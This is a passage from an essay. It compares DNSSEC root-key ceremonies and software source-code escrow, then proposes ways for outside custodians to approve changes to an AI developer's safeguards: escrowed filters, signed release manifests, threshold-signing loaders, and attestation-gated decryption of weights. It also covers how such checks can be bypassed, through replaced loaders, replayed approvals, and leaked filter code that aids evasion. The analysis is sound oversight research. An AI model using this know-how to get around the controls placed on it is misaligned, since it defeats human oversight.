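In 2007 the Internet Governance Project, a group of academics who study internet policy, proposed taking governments out of the process. *A proposal for signing the root* described a small number of non-governmental "root key operators". Each would create its own KSK and ZSK, sign a complete copy of the root zone and send it to the company that compiled the zone, which would merge the copies. The owner of a resolver could rely on any operator's key. The group argued that having several equal operators would let the system survive the failure of one and would spread the legal liability that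 might otherwise deter a single organisation from signing.

The plan had no threshold, so a resolver would accept the signature of any one operator it trusted. That would have made a lockout very unlikely but capture by an attacker comparatively easy. The group recognised that a rogue operator could sign an altered zone, and relied on the compiler to compare the copies before publication. But a thief with an operator's key could bypass that check by sending forged answers straight to resolvers. One reader commented that the operators would have little choice but to sign blindly what they received. Another, Thierry Moreau, suggested that the compiler should switch DNSSEC off automatically if too few operators cooperated. This would have given the operators a collective veto, but an alarming one, because using it would have removed DNSSEC's protection.

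VeriSign's *Root Zone Signing Proposal* (2008) would instead have divided control of a single KSK among the twelve organisations that run the root servers, which publish the root zone. The KSK would sit in an HSM at VeriSign's centre in Mountain View, California. At the first meeting, each operator would receive a green plastic key with an electronic serial number and choose a PIN for it. VeriSign suggested a threshold of one fewer than half the operators present, or five if all twelve came. They would meet once a year and sign twelve monthly sets of keys in advance.

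VeriSign reasoned that a single organisation could fail, or be taken over by others who wanted the root. The operators had no stake in the zone's contents and had a long public record. In his slides for the *DNSSEC Root Zone Signing Proposal*, Pat Kane of VeriSign described the company as a custodian that keeps the key safe but cannot use it.

Brenden Kuerbis of the Internet Governance Project objected that nine of the twelve operators were based in the United States, including an army laboratory, the Defense Department's computing centres and a NASA research centre. He argued that the American authorities could therefore reach five keys directly or indirectly, according to DNSSEC Blog's *VeriSign wants to share (a small part of) the DNSSEC keys* (2008), and he wanted a quota for operators elsewhere. The objection is sound, and the five-key threshold made the problem worse. Eight operators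 would have had to refuse to leave fewer than five willing, and only three were outside the country. VeriSign was also an operator, so it would have needed only four others.

ICANN had a rival plan, under which it would check change requests, compile the zone and hold both keys, leaving VeriSign only to distribute the result. The Commerce Department at first forbade ICANN to publish the plan. On 9 October 2008 the department asked for comments on six models, which covered both companies' ideas and several others.

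The sixth, which NTIA called "M of N", was closest to today's threshold cryptography. Several organisations would generate the KSK together and sign with shares of it. NTIA did not specify the threshold. It warned that more participants would complicate the work, so it applied the idea only to the KSK, which would be used much less often than the ZSK. Of the three plans, only this one would have given outsiders actual shares of the root key.

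The 2010 compromise gave ICANN the KSK, Verisign the ZSK, and volunteers the means of activating ICANN's HSMs. The most likely reason for this division is that it disrupted the existing organisations least. ICANN had argued for signing where staff check the requests, because every transfer between organisations is a chance for corruption. Verisign had made much the same argument for signing where staff compile the file. Splitting the keys gave each of them something close to its old job. Wessels writes that the two roles "align naturally" with those the organisations already had, which is about the closest the participants' accounts come to an official reason. NTIA had also pointed out that signing need not change anyone's role.

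The compromise kept VeriSign's idea of an HSM that needs several outsiders' tokens, but replaced the root server operators with individuals, possibly in response to the complaint about American agencies. Under VeriSign's plan, the operators would have held their own tokens and known their own PINs, and the company with the hardware could not have used the key without them. ICANN's volunteers were given neither protection.

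### A jammed safe and a pandemic

For ten years the difference had no practical consequence. IANA reserved the day after each ceremony in case something went wrong, and never needed it. Then two successive ceremonies in 2020 had problems.

On 11 February, the day before a ceremony at El Segundo, staff replacing the lock on a safe found that it accepted the combination but the bolt did not move. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, setting off defences built into the lock. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) reports that staff took shifts guarding the secure room while he worked. IANA worried most that volunteers would have to fly home before the safe was open, leaving too few to activate the HSM. They stayed, and the ceremony took place four days late.

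The second problem was the coronavirus. IANA had planned the next ceremony for 23 April at Culpeper. On 26 March, Davies set out three options on a mailing list for DNS operators (message preserved in the reply by Myasoedov, 2020). IANA could go ahead as planned, choose another date and use only volunteers living in the United States, or hold a ceremony with staff alone, which the designers of the facilities had provided for. By then he was concentrating on the third option. Staff would use three volunteers' cards, which they would get by having the volunteers send their box keys or by drilling the boxes. They had already drilled the boxes of two volunteers who resigned.

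Sergey Myasoedov replied that using the cards without the volunteers present "will shatter confidence" in the whole model. Davies asked what worried him and said that IANA might have no choice. Myasoedov answered that staff could perform any operation with the KSK without the volunteers there, and that only the volunteers gave people confidence. Davies disagreed with the second point, writing that anyone could watch the process and that an outside firm audited it.

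Another participant asked how anyone could prove that nothing bad happened after the cameras went off, when the staff would still have a pile of volunteers' keys. Kisteleki thought no one could. He noted that the volunteer's key was evidently optional and the PIN was no secret, so the system required some trust in the staff, which he did not doubt existed. João Damas, himself a volunteer, expected staff and perhaps a locksmith to force the boxes open while everyone else watched closely. He called this both the least desirable option and the most likely.

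In the end nobody had to drill, because four of the seven El Segundo volunteers wrapped their keys in opaque material, sealed them in tamper-evident bags and sent each one to a different member of staff. The bags stayed sealed until the ceremony, where the volunteers could see on video that their keys were as they had left them. IANA moved the ceremony to El Segundo because its staff lived nearby, and obtained permission to enter the building during the lockdown. The seven people who attended in person all worked for ICANN or PTI. The volunteers and other absent participants joined a private video call in which they could interrupt, and the auditor watched remotely.

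The staff signed for three quarters instead of one, which IANA's policy had allowed for only since a revision on 7 April. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) explained the choice as a balance between the danger of having no ceremony and the danger of having many signatures made in advance. Pavez (2020), IANA's manager of cryptographic keys, recorded that the last of these signatures went to Verisign on 16 November. IANA therefore used the KSK once in April, with no outsider in the room, and did not need anyone's approval again until the following year.

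Myasoedov's prediction did not visibly come true. Resolver operators kept using the root key, and the sixteen consecutive clean audits to 2025 must include that year. The volunteers had agreed to the plan, and Davies reported that they were broadly supportive. The episode therefore shows how the system copes when volunteers are absent but willing, and there has been no public test of what happens when they are unwilling.

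The episode did show the effects of a complete stoppage. If staff could not activate the KSK at all, the ICANN board's last option was to stop signing the root (plan quoted in Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause "high risk of widespread outages", ICANN says*). Thousands of resolver operators would have had to turn off DNSSEC checking at short notice. The existing signatures ran out in July, and any resolver still checking after that would have rejected every answer that depended on the root.

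### New machines and a new key

The pandemic also delayed replacing the KSK itself, which Verisign and ICANN had meant to do every three years. Wessels and Arends (2026), of Verisign and ICANN respectively, describe the sequence. The volunteers did not return to normal attendance until 2022. In 2023 IANA generated a new KSK, but the manufacturer was about to end support for the HSMs, and the key would have stayed in use longer than the HSMs. IANA retired that key, bought HSMs from another vendor and generated KSK-2024 on them.

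To change HSM vendors, IANA had to revise its policy in March 2024 so that staff could run the older Keyper HSMs alongside the new Thales Luna ones. The policy required level 4, an upper level, under the older US standard for such devices. Under the newer standard, it accepts level 3 and even devices that are still under review.

Work on the new equipment continued into 2026. At the February ceremony staff brought a backup HSM into service, and IANA scheduled two others to be destroyed at a ceremony on 12 August, according to its page *DNSSEC Information*. Staff ran the signing program three times in February. Judging by the log names, one run continued the planned key change and the other two prepared for a return to the previous stage. Three volunteers' cards therefore enabled both options, and the operators could choose between them later without the volunteers. The preparation was prudent,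 and only an objection from people in the room could have prevented it.

The switch depended on the resolvers. IANA published the new public key in the root zone in January 2025. A resolver that updates automatically trusts a new key only after seeing and checking it for 30 days. Some resolvers report to the root servers which keys they hold, and after about 500 days more than 95% of those held the new one. About 3.5% still held the original key from 2010, which ICANN revoked in 2019. These percentages cover only the resolvers that send reports, and they count each resolver equally regardless of how many users it has.

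ICANN had postponed the first such change by a year, from October 2017 to October 2018, because the early reports were confusing and some software still lacked the new key. The 2018 change caused a few disruptions, which Wessels and Arends attribute to the affected organisations' poor preparation.

At 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026, the root began to use signatures from KSK-2024 alone. From then on, any resolver that checked signatures but lacked the new key would fail to find addresses. On 15 October, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, and that it had received reports of some affected systems and was assessing them, according to a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS, *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). The effects look small so far, though four days is a short time to judge.

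ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Revocation signals resolvers to stop trusting a key, but some still have the 2010 key, which shows that the signal doesn't reach all of them. Anyone who kept the old private key could still deceive those resolvers. The policy requires staff to wait 30 days and then destroy a superseded key at the next ceremony at each site, which is one of the times a witness is most useful. A later key change will probably also change the signature type. ICANN consulted on this between February and April 2026 and received 12 submissions, according to its summary, *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026).

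### If the volunteers said no

If Verisign's representative cannot vouch for a request that IANA brings to El Segundo, and staff want to sign it anyway, a volunteer can object aloud on the broadcast. If only three crypto officers have come and one walks out, staff must switch off the HSM under the policy, so one person can stop the ceremony that morning.

Stopping the ceremonies for longer would take more people. Five of the seven crypto officers at El Segundo would have to refuse, since any three can activate the HSM. IANA could then use Culpeper, where the HSMs contain the same KSK and a different group of seven holds the box keys. Blocking both sites would take ten refusals, five at each site. IANA could also replace the volunteers, as it considered doing in 2020 for those who could not travel.

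Even if ten volunteers refused, staff could still drill open the safe deposit boxes and use the cards inside with the published PIN. The policy covers volunteers who are "unavailable" but doesn't mention those who decline, so ICANN's managers would have to decide whether a refusal counts as an absence. They would be under pressure to say yes, because the existing signatures would expire within weeks or months and ordinary users would then lose access to websites. A volunteer with a good reason to refuse would also know this.

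The volunteers can expose misuse much more easily than they can prevent it. Davies described undetected access as the designers' main concern, because ICANN can replace the KSK if it learns of a theft. To use the key secretly, the access manager, the administrator, the internal witness and at least one safe controller would have to conspire, defeat the alarms and open three boxes. They would then have to restore the locks and seals well enough to fool the volunteers at the next ceremony. As with FROST, nobody could tell from the signature who had taken part, so all the evidence would be in the videos, the logs and the witnesses' memories.

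Replacing the root key is slow. KSK-2024 took 21 months from publication to use. An emergency replacement would be faster, but resolvers that update automatically would still need 30 days, and others would need a person to update them. In 2020, Davies raised the idea of a standby key that resolvers would already trust before an emergency. He acknowledged that this would be difficult, because ICANN would have to guard the second key as securely as the first and keep it somewhere the same disaster could not reach.

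The recovery share holders are more independent than the crypto officers in one respect, because they keep their secret shares themselves and nobody can get them by drilling open a safe deposit box in El Segundo. If three of the seven refused, the other four could not rebuild the key that decrypts the backup. But IANA needs their shares only after an equipment disaster. The policy also requires a procedure for the loss of more than four shares, so IANA does not treat even these seven as indispensable while an HSM still works.

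Access to the two US sites is a weak point. In *Signing the root in public* (2025), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, a volunteer worries that the government could keep him and his colleagues from reaching the facilities. In that case, whoever was inside could still use the staff-only procedure.

The volunteers can halt an ordinary ceremony and make an improper one embarrassing, but they cannot stop ICANN if it is prepared to break open their boxes on camera. They would have a real veto if they took the cards home, chose their own PINs and left staff no other way to activate the HSMs, much as VeriSign proposed in 2008. The pandemic is a weaker argument against this than it seems, because four volunteers sent their metal keys to Los Angeles and could have sent cards in the same bags and told staff their PINs. Keeping the cards on site makes a difference when volunteers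 are dead, unreachable or opposed, but a rule that lets staff proceed without dead or unreachable volunteers also lets them proceed without volunteers who refuse.

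## What does source-code escrow do, and where does it break down?

A source-code escrow agent keeps the deposit on its own premises, and the software's owner can take that copy back only under the contract. ICANN owns the building, safes and boxes at El Segundo, so it can bypass a volunteer who refuses. The agent is a stronger custodian than the volunteers in this respect, but its job is narrower because it only releases a deposit and has no approval role.

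Customers usually receive software as object code, which a machine can run but people cannot practically read or repair. The supplier keeps the source code, the text that its programmers write. If the supplier closes, nobody else can fix a bug or adapt the program to a new tax rule. But a supplier that gave every customer the source code would risk leaks and copycat products. Under an escrow agreement, the supplier deposits a copy of the source code with a neutral company, and the customer gets it only if the supplier fails in some agreed way.

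If the accounting company's largest customer asks for this protection, the company, the customer and the agent sign one contract. For software with many users, the agent may instead sign a contract with the supplier alone. NIPC Law's *An Escrow Case at Last* (2015), a barrister's commentary, describes both forms and says that agents' contracts have changed little in thirty years.

### A deposit that a stranger could use

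According to Baldia's 2023 guide for lawyers, *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, the deposit should let a reasonably technical person run, maintain and change the software without the supplier's help. Besides the source code, that person needs the build scripts that turn it into a working program, the specifications, the maintenance notes and any third-party software the program depends on.

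The deposit also goes out of date. Baldia suggests a new deposit with every release, or about every 60 days while a supplier is still writing a custom program. If the accounting company deposits its code in January and changes its payroll module in June, a customer who receives the January code in July won't have the source code for the payroll module it now uses.

The escrow agent, or someone else with the skill, can test the deposit. NCC Group's *Escrow Verification Services* describes four levels of testing. At the second level, testers build a working program from the deposit. At the third, they compare it with the copy the customer is running, and at the fourth they recreate the customer's computing environment and run test scripts in it. The third level matters most for custody, because it provides the only evidence that the deposit matches the program the supplier actually supplies.

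A copy of the source code is of little use without permission to use it, so the customer also needs a licence. Suppliers normally keep ownership and let the customer change the code only to maintain it for internal use. Under those terms, the customer may hire programmers to fix the accounting software but may not sell the result.

Published figures on failed deposits come almost entirely from one escrow firm, Iron Mountain, which also sold deposit verification. Its *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) reported that 66% of deposits were incomplete and that 92% needed further input from programmers. If both figures describe the same deposits, about a quarter were counted as complete but still needed that input. NCC Group's *Enterprise Escrow Best Practices Report*, which covers Iron Mountain's business, reports that over 76% of deposits sent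 in for analysis were incomplete. An Iron Mountain sales profile gives 80–90%, citing unnamed studies.

The figures suggest that customers should not assume an untested deposit will work. They cannot show how often customers have received a useless one, because deposits sent for analysis are not a random sample and a missing note may be counted the same as a missing program.

### The customer asks and the supplier objects

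Some of the common release conditions Baldia lists are easy to check, such as bankruptcy, the sale of the supplier or the end of support for the product, but others need judgment, especially a supplier's "material" failure to perform its obligations.

Suppose the accounting program starts to miscalculate holiday pay, and the company sends two repairs that don't work. The customer decides that support has failed, tells the agent in writing that a release condition has occurred, and asks for the source code. The agent sends the request to the company within about five business days.

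The company then has a fixed period, usually 30 days, to send "contrary instructions". In an Iron Mountain clause collected by Law Insider, it has only ten business days. It must state in writing, on letterhead and with an authorised signature, that the condition has not occurred or that it has cured the problem, but the clause does not require proof. If the company does not respond, the agent releases the code. If it objects, the agent keeps the code, and the two sides must settle the dispute under their contract.

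About five weeks may therefore pass before anyone examines the holiday pay fault. Many contracts then send the dispute to arbitration, a private hearing before a judge whom the parties choose. Under a clause from another agent, DSI, also collected by Law Insider, the agent keeps storing the deposit until both sides instruct it jointly, the dispute procedure ends or a court gives an order. A customer with a payroll to run can ask for shorter periods or the right to seek an urgent court order, but it has to negotiate these terms before the trouble starts.

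Escrow agents have good reasons not to decide for themselves whether to release the code. An agent would have to read the contract, study the fault and hear both sides, all for a storage fee. The supplier could sue over its lost secrets if the agent released the code wrongly, and the customer could sue over its broken payroll if the agent wrongly refused. Agents resist that liability in their contracts, and Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, counts their limited liability among escrow's weaknesses. He also argues that releases are so infrequent that many customers may not need escrow.

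An agent facing two competing claims can pass the dispute to someone else. In a lawsuit known as interpleader, someone who holds property that others claim brings the rivals before a court, offers to hand over the property and leaves them to argue their claims. Judges developed the procedure for holders such as banks and insurers, who wanted to avoid paying the same money twice. Baldia's guide does not use the term, but it allows the agent to transfer the deposit to a court or arbitrator, or to a person they choose, which has much the same effect. This takes the agent out of the dispute, but the customer must still wait for it to be resolved.

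### FilmFlex asks for its code

NIPC Law found very few court cases about escrow in any common-law country, and described *Filmflex Movies Ltd v Piksel Ltd* as one of the first in England. FilmFlex streamed films for companies such as Virgin Media on a platform that Piksel had built. Their main 2012 contract required Piksel to deposit the source code with NCC and update it at least every three months.

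The two companies had agreed on generous release conditions, one of which was FilmFlex's appointment of another developer. They then signed NCC's printed form without reconciling it with that agreement. The form covered little besides the supplier's insolvency or death, the end of its business and a failure to keep the deposit current. SCL's *Investing in business continuity*, a British article on why escrow fails customers, lists three common causes, including this habit of treating an agent's terms as fixed.

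In 2014 a company that Piksel regarded as a competitor bought FilmFlex. That November, FilmFlex appointed another developer, Aditi, and went to court to get the code. It wanted Aditi to start reading the code immediately, because Virgin Media had asked for a new feature and might go elsewhere. Barling (2014), in *Filmflex Movies Ltd v Piksel Ltd*, refused. FilmFlex had already estimated its likely losses, so Piksel could compensate it later, but Piksel's loss would be "almost impossible to calculate", because Aditi could not unlearn what it had read and no court could police how it used that knowledge.

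At the trial in February 2015, Piksel argued that the NCC form had replaced the earlier conditions, but Rose (2015), the trial judge, disagreed. FilmFlex accepted that it could not demand the code directly from NCC, since none of the events on the printed form had occurred. But Rose found that Piksel had promised FilmFlex that the code would be released if another developer came in, so Piksel had to join in instructing NCC to hand it over. She also found that FilmFlex had a right to a copy from Piksel itself, with or without the escrow.

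FilmFlex won because of its main contract with Piksel. The escrow agreement alone would have got it nothing. FilmFlex also had an expedited trial, which not every customer can expect. NCC, the escrow agent, made no decisions at any stage. The case suggests that escrow agents stay neutral, but also that a neutral agent won't enforce a bargain on its own initiative.

### When the supplier goes bankrupt

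American law makes a bankruptcy filing one of the less dependable triggers for releasing escrowed source code, even though the filing is public and dated and an agent can confirm it in a minute. Raymond, who had worked for an escrow supplier, set out the reasons in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers* (2007).

When a company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay forbids others to take or control its property without the bankruptcy court's permission. Raymond describes a 1987 appeal decision, *In re Computer Communications*, in which a buyer ended its contract after the seller filed. The judges held that the buyer had to ask the court first, even if it had a valid reason to end the contract, and the buyer had to pay punitive damages. If the deposited code still belongs to the bankrupt supplier, a customer who presses the escrow agent for it runs a similar risk.

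A second obstacle is section 365(e) of the Bankruptcy Code, which overrides terms that end or change a debtor's contract solely because the debtor is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy. Lawyers call these ipso facto clauses, and a term that releases the code if the supplier files for bankruptcy looks very much like one.

The trustee, who manages the bankrupt company's affairs, has a further power. Under the U.S. Code's *Executory contracts and unexpired leases*, the trustee may keep or reject most contracts that both sides are still performing, if the court agrees. In *Lubrizol* (1985), an appeal court let a bankrupt licensor reject a technology licence and left the customer with only a claim for money against a company that had little. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n). (In 2019 the Supreme Court also rejected *Lubrizol*'s reasoning, in a trademark case, and held that rejection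 does not take back rights already granted.)

Under section 365(n), a customer whose licence the trustee rejects may choose to keep its rights to the intellectual property as they stood just before the bankruptcy filing, provided it keeps paying royalties. The protection extends to any supplementary agreement, and the Senate's report on the bill gave escrow as an example. The customer also has some protection before the trustee decides, so the trustee cannot defeat its rights simply by waiting.

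The customer keeps only what existed on the day of the bankruptcy filing. If the accounting company had stopped updating its deposit a year earlier, the law would not require anyone to write the missing code. Westermeier (2010), in *Strategies Relating to the U.S. Bankruptcy Laws and Information Technology*, points out that the customer also loses maintenance and support, and that this is when it most needs the source code.

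Raymond could not say whether section 365(n) preserves a release triggered by the bankruptcy filing alone, because the two provisions conflict and no court had settled the point. He advised customers to choose a different trigger, such as the trustee's rejection of the licence or a failure to maintain the program. Westermeier advised granting the source-code licence at the outset, so that the customer's right already exists when the supplier files. Both remedies seem sensible, but the parties may dispute whether the supplier has failed to maintain the program, whereas anyone can look up a bankruptcy filing.

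English law interferes less with the release trigger than US law does, but it gives the customer less help afterwards. NCC's printed form in the FilmFlex case made the supplier's winding up a release event. A restriction Parliament introduced in 2020 mainly stops suppliers from ending contracts with insolvent customers, whereas here the supplier is the insolvent party. An older rule against stripping assets from an insolvent company might invalidate an unusual escrow, but courts have tended to uphold arrangements made in good faith for commercial reasons. England has no counterpart to section 365(n), so the customer depends on the wording of its licence.

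### Hosted software and compulsory deposits

Many customers now use software that runs on servers the supplier rents. If the supplier fails, source code is a slow remedy, because the customer has no running copy of the software and may not have its own data. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* therefore covers access credentials as well as code, and requires a fresh deposit after each release.

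Holding credentials is riskier for an escrow agent than holding old source code, because a thief can use a working password to a live service the same day. The supplier can also change the password, so someone has to test it regularly. Even with a working password, the agent still has to persuade the hosting company to keep the servers on, which usually means paying the bill.

Software customers must negotiate for escrow, but ICANN's standard contract requires it of registrars, the companies that sell domain names. A registrar must regularly deposit its records of who registered which name, either with ICANN or with an agent that ICANN approves. Its customers could lose their names if those records vanished. The agent may use the data only to check that they are complete and in the right format. If the contract ends without renewal, the agent releases the data to ICANN, which can then move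 the names to another registrar.

Registrar data escrow avoids much of the argument about release conditions. ICANN can end the contract of a registrar that breaks the rules, and ending the contract triggers release of the data to ICANN. A registrar that objects has to challenge ICANN's decision, since the escrow agent has nothing to decide. The drawback is that one body sets the terms, judges the breach and collects the deposit. Registrars accept this because they cannot sell names in .com without ICANN's accreditation. Few software customers have that much power over a supplier.

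### Handing over and holding back

Escrow agents do best with release conditions that a clerk could verify. NCC Group's *The Case for Technology Escrow* gives the example of a publishing company whose software developer ran out of money and closed. Nobody was likely to object to the release. By contrast, SourceFile (2000), an escrow agent's standard agreement, permits release if circumstances show with "reasonable certainty" that the supplier is unable or unwilling to meet its obligations, including correcting defects. This wording protects the customer on paper, but any objection from the supplier leads to a lawsuit.

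A dispute in source-code escrow leaves the deposit where it is, which favours the supplier because the customer wants it released. At a gate, the system's owner wants to proceed, so a dispute favours the custodians. A vague standard such as "we are not satisfied that this is safe" can therefore give an outsider real power at a gate, though it would be nearly worthless in escrow.

Ordinary escrow also relies on a single custodian, so one burglary could expose the deposit. The customer may also not know in ten years who owns the agent. NCC Group, for example, bought Iron Mountain's escrow business in 2021 and later renamed its own escrow arm Escode. The parties could encrypt the deposit and split the key among several custodians. At least one escrow firm has done similar work, holding a key share for a service that recovers cryptocurrency wallets. Splitting the key would help protect against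 theft but would not address the supplier's objections.

### An escrow for AI safeguards

An AI developer could try to bind itself through escrow by depositing the filters, standing instructions and settings that limit its chatbot. The escrow agent would release them to three outside researchers if the developer weakened them. The developer would risk disclosure of its own secrets to guarantee that it kept the limits in place.

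Suppose teachers complain that the chatbot refuses ordinary chemistry questions, and the developer loosens the filter. The researchers find that the chatbot also answers some dangerous questions now, and they ask the escrow agent for the deposit. The developer replies that the new filter makes fewer mistakes overall and sends the agent contrary instructions. The agent can't judge who is right, so it keeps the deposit, and the chatbot runs with the looser filter for months.

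The parties could agree on plainer triggers, such as having the agent release the deposit if the developer changed a filter without depositing the new version within ten days, or if a named laboratory reported a score below an agreed figure on a fixed test. But someone must be able to see what the developer is running. Testers in ordinary escrow compare their build with the program on the customer's own computer, and a chatbot's users have no such copy. Refusals trained into the model are also hard to deposit because they are part of the weights. Depositing only the filters would leave those refusals out, and depositing the weights would give thieves a second place to steal the model.

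A release might also help people evade the filters, since the code shows what they look for and the developer may still be using most of it. Barling's point about Aditi applies here with more force, because a reader who learns how to evade a filter can't unlearn it either. The researchers could promise secrecy, but then the developer would no longer face damaging publicity. Without the weights, they also could not run a safer version of the chatbot themselves. The threat is weak if the filters contain little of value, and responsible researchers would hesitate to carry it out if they contain a lot.

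The researchers would also be in a poor legal position. Section 365(n) protects licensees, and people entitled only to receive a file after misconduct may not qualify. They would need a licence from the start, perhaps one to test the safeguards, and a lawyer would have to draft it with the developer's bankruptcy in mind.

Safeguard escrow makes more sense when the developer fails and another company buys the weights. The buyer might get the model without the separate filters and settings that made it safe to offer, or without anyone who understood them. An escrow agent with a tested, current deposit could give the buyer those filters and settings, and nobody would have much reason to object. A regulator or a large customer could require such a deposit, as ICANN does with registrars. The deposit would also preserve a dated copy of the old safeguards, so an auditor could compare them with the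 new ones without relying on the developer's memory.

None of this would stop a solvent developer from weakening its safeguards on a Tuesday afternoon. For that, outsiders would need a gate.

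## How could outside keyholders approve changes to an AI system's safeguards?

Custodians who approve changes need something exact to sign, because a request to "make the chemistry filter a little less strict" could cover almost any file.

A release manifest specifies exactly what keyholders are asked to approve. It is a signed list of the weights, filters and settings that may run together, with a fingerprint for each file. If anyone alters a single character of a file, its fingerprint no longer matches the list. The manifest covers the whole combination because a filter that works well with one model may work badly with another.

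### What a manifest can pin down

A chatbot's behaviour depends on more than its weights. Before each conversation, the developer's software gives the model standing instructions, often called the system prompt. Filter programs score questions or answers and block some of them. Monitoring programs record conversations and flag suspicious ones for staff. Access rules determine which customers get which version, so a research hospital might have a looser filter than the public. A manifest can specify part of each of these components.

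| What the developer can change | What the manifest fixes exactly | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, including trained refusals | Every number in the file | How the model answers questions that nobody has tested |
| System instructions | The standing text | Dates, customers' own instructions and other text added to each conversation |
| Filters | The filter program and the score at which it blocks | Lists of banned terms that staff update daily, unless the manifest includes them |
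| Monitoring | The program that records and flags | Whether anyone reads the flags |
| Access rules | The rule, such as "verified laboratories only" | Whether a given customer really is a laboratory |

Weights are the easiest of these to identify exactly, although trained refusals were the hardest safeguard to put in escrow. If the developer retrains the model to refuse less, the fingerprint changes and the old approval no longer applies. But correcting one trivial number also changes the fingerprint, so custodians need tests to learn how much the model's behaviour has changed.

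Existing schemes for signing AI models also verify only identity. In *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google paper, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) proposed signing models so that users could confirm that a download came unaltered from its maker. They were responding to malicious models shared online in 2023 and early 2024, and they left the quality of a model's behaviour to later papers. They also warned that protecting the model alone is not enough, because an attacker can target the training data, the computers that serve the model or the application that uses it. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, already let them sign their uploads, but few did, probably because managing a signing key is a chore.

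### A loader that counts signatures

In the simpler of two designs, the computers that run the model for users load only a release that enough custodians have signed. The developer freezes the release, computes the fingerprints and writes the manifest, which includes a version number and an expiry date. It sends the manifest and the test results to the five custodians. Each custodian who agrees signs that exact manifest with their own key. The developer then copies the files and the signed manifest to its serving computers.

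On each of those computers, a small program called a loader acts as the verifier. It checks that three different custodians on its list have signed, that the version number is higher than the current one, that the manifest has not expired, and that every file matches its fingerprint. If every check passes, the loader starts the new release; otherwise, the machine keeps running the old one.

The version number and expiry date stop someone from reusing an old approval. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, describes a system in which a named person must authorise halted AI agents to resume. In a simulation, he submitted one validly signed approval 1,000 times within its five-minute time limit. A verifier that checked only the time accepted all 1,000 copies, while one that also recorded each approval's identifier accepted only the first. Without such a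 check, a developer that got permission to loosen a filter for one weekend could use that permission again in March.

Software distributors have dealt with similar problems for years. Sigstore's *Security model* describes The Update Framework (TUF) as a set of protocols that protect software distribution against known kinds of attack. TUF gives separate jobs to separate keys, each with its own expiry date. In a schedule that Thomson Reuters (2026) published in June, the root file expires a year later and the timestamp expires within a week, so a computer that keeps receiving old files should detect the problem in days.

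The same schedule requires only one signature for the root, from the one person on the list. TUF lets the operator decide how many root keys and signatures to require. Repository Service for TUF's *Signing Keys*, a guide to one implementation, explains that an organisation declares its number of root keys and sets the threshold at a ceremony. All the holders must take part in the ceremony, but afterwards the threshold number of holders is enough. If a developer advertised "TUF-based signing" for its safeguards, customers therefore could not tell from that how many people had to agree.

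Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, divides control of its root of trust among several organisations. Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root* announced a livestreamed ceremony for 18 June 2021, at which five people would create keys on hardware tokens. All five would sign the first set of rules, and a majority would have to sign any later change. The default threshold in Sigstore's root-signing instructions is three signatures.

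Two of Sigstore's first five key holders worked for Red Hat, one for Google, one for New York University and one for Purdue University. Three holders had to approve any change, so Red Hat and any one of the other employers could supply enough people. Sigstore planned to limit such concentration by replacing holders after about a year and a half on average. The project had apparently not settled on term limits by January 2023, when a contributor added "Evaluating term limits for root key holders" to its list of open tasks.

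Sigstore's keyholders decide which keys and services its users' programs should trust. They do not examine the software that others sign with Sigstore, much as the root key volunteers do not examine the contents of the root zone. They planned to meet only every four months. Custodians of an AI system's safeguards would have to judge what they sign, and would have to do so far more often.

The loader design has two weaknesses as a check on the developer. The developer's staff install the loader and could replace it. Because the weights are stored unencrypted on the developer's machines, anyone who copies them can also run the model elsewhere without a loader.

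### Sending the key only to an approved machine

In the second design, the developer encrypts the weights and the custodians each hold a share of the decryption key. They release the key only to hardware that proves it is running the approved safeguards.

The proof depends on processors that can close off part of their memory from the rest of the machine and from the staff who run it. The processor computes a fingerprint of each program as it loads into the protected part, then signs the fingerprints with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement of which software the machine is running is called an attestation.

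When a serving computer starts, it creates a new pair of keys inside its protected memory and asks the custodians' devices for their shares of the decryption key. Each device replies with a random number, which the computer must include in its attestation so nobody can reuse an old one. The attestation also includes the computer's new public key. The device checks the chip maker's signature, the random number and the fingerprints, which must match a manifest that three custodians have approved. If everything matches, the device encrypts its share with the new public key, so only the protected memory can read it, and sends it. Once the computer has three shares, it rebuilds the decryption key, decrypts the weights and starts to answer users. The rebuilt key disappears when the power goes off.

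A large developer may restart computers all day, and no panel of volunteers could approve each restart. So people would approve the manifest, and unattended devices would apply their decision. Those devices must be reliable. If each were out of service 1% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than three of the five would be working for about five minutes a year. If the same cloud company ran all five, a single outage could stop them all at once.

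If custodians disappear, the serving computers keep running their current release under the first design. Under the second, they run it only until they restart. If one computer in fifty restarted each day and none could get the key, the service would lose about 45% of its computers in a month. Custodians might approve a doubtful request because they know that withholding the key could take the chatbot away from hospitals and schools. It would be safer to let the devices keep releasing the key for the last approved manifest while the custodians argue about the next one.

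In return, the second design makes stolen files useless to a thief without the key. But it rebuilds the key in one place, which threshold signing avoids. If a flaw in one processor leaked the key, a thief could decrypt any stolen copy of the weights encrypted with it, even after the developer switched to a new key.

*Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) describes a demonstration that comes close to this design. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and the start-up Mithril Security packaged a model to run in an enclave, Intel's version of protected memory. The owner could lease the model to a borrower who ran it on their own machines without seeing the weights. The owner also received reliable usage figures and had an off-switch that the borrower could not remove.

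The institute said that the prototype was not necessarily deployable as it stood, because it ran on Intel's general-purpose processors, which limited its performance, and needed protection against certain hardware attacks. It said that Nvidia's H100 chips, made for AI, also had the necessary features but that few projects used them for this purpose. In the demonstration, the "AI custodian" is the model's owner, so the off-switch protects the owner against its customer. Using the same technique to restrict the developer would require someone else to hold the key.

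Attestation shows which filter is running but not whether the filter works. It also relies on the chip maker, which could in principle sign false statements. A user's phone could also check the serving computer's attestation before sending a question, so that the developer's staff would no longer control every verifier.

### A request to loosen a filter
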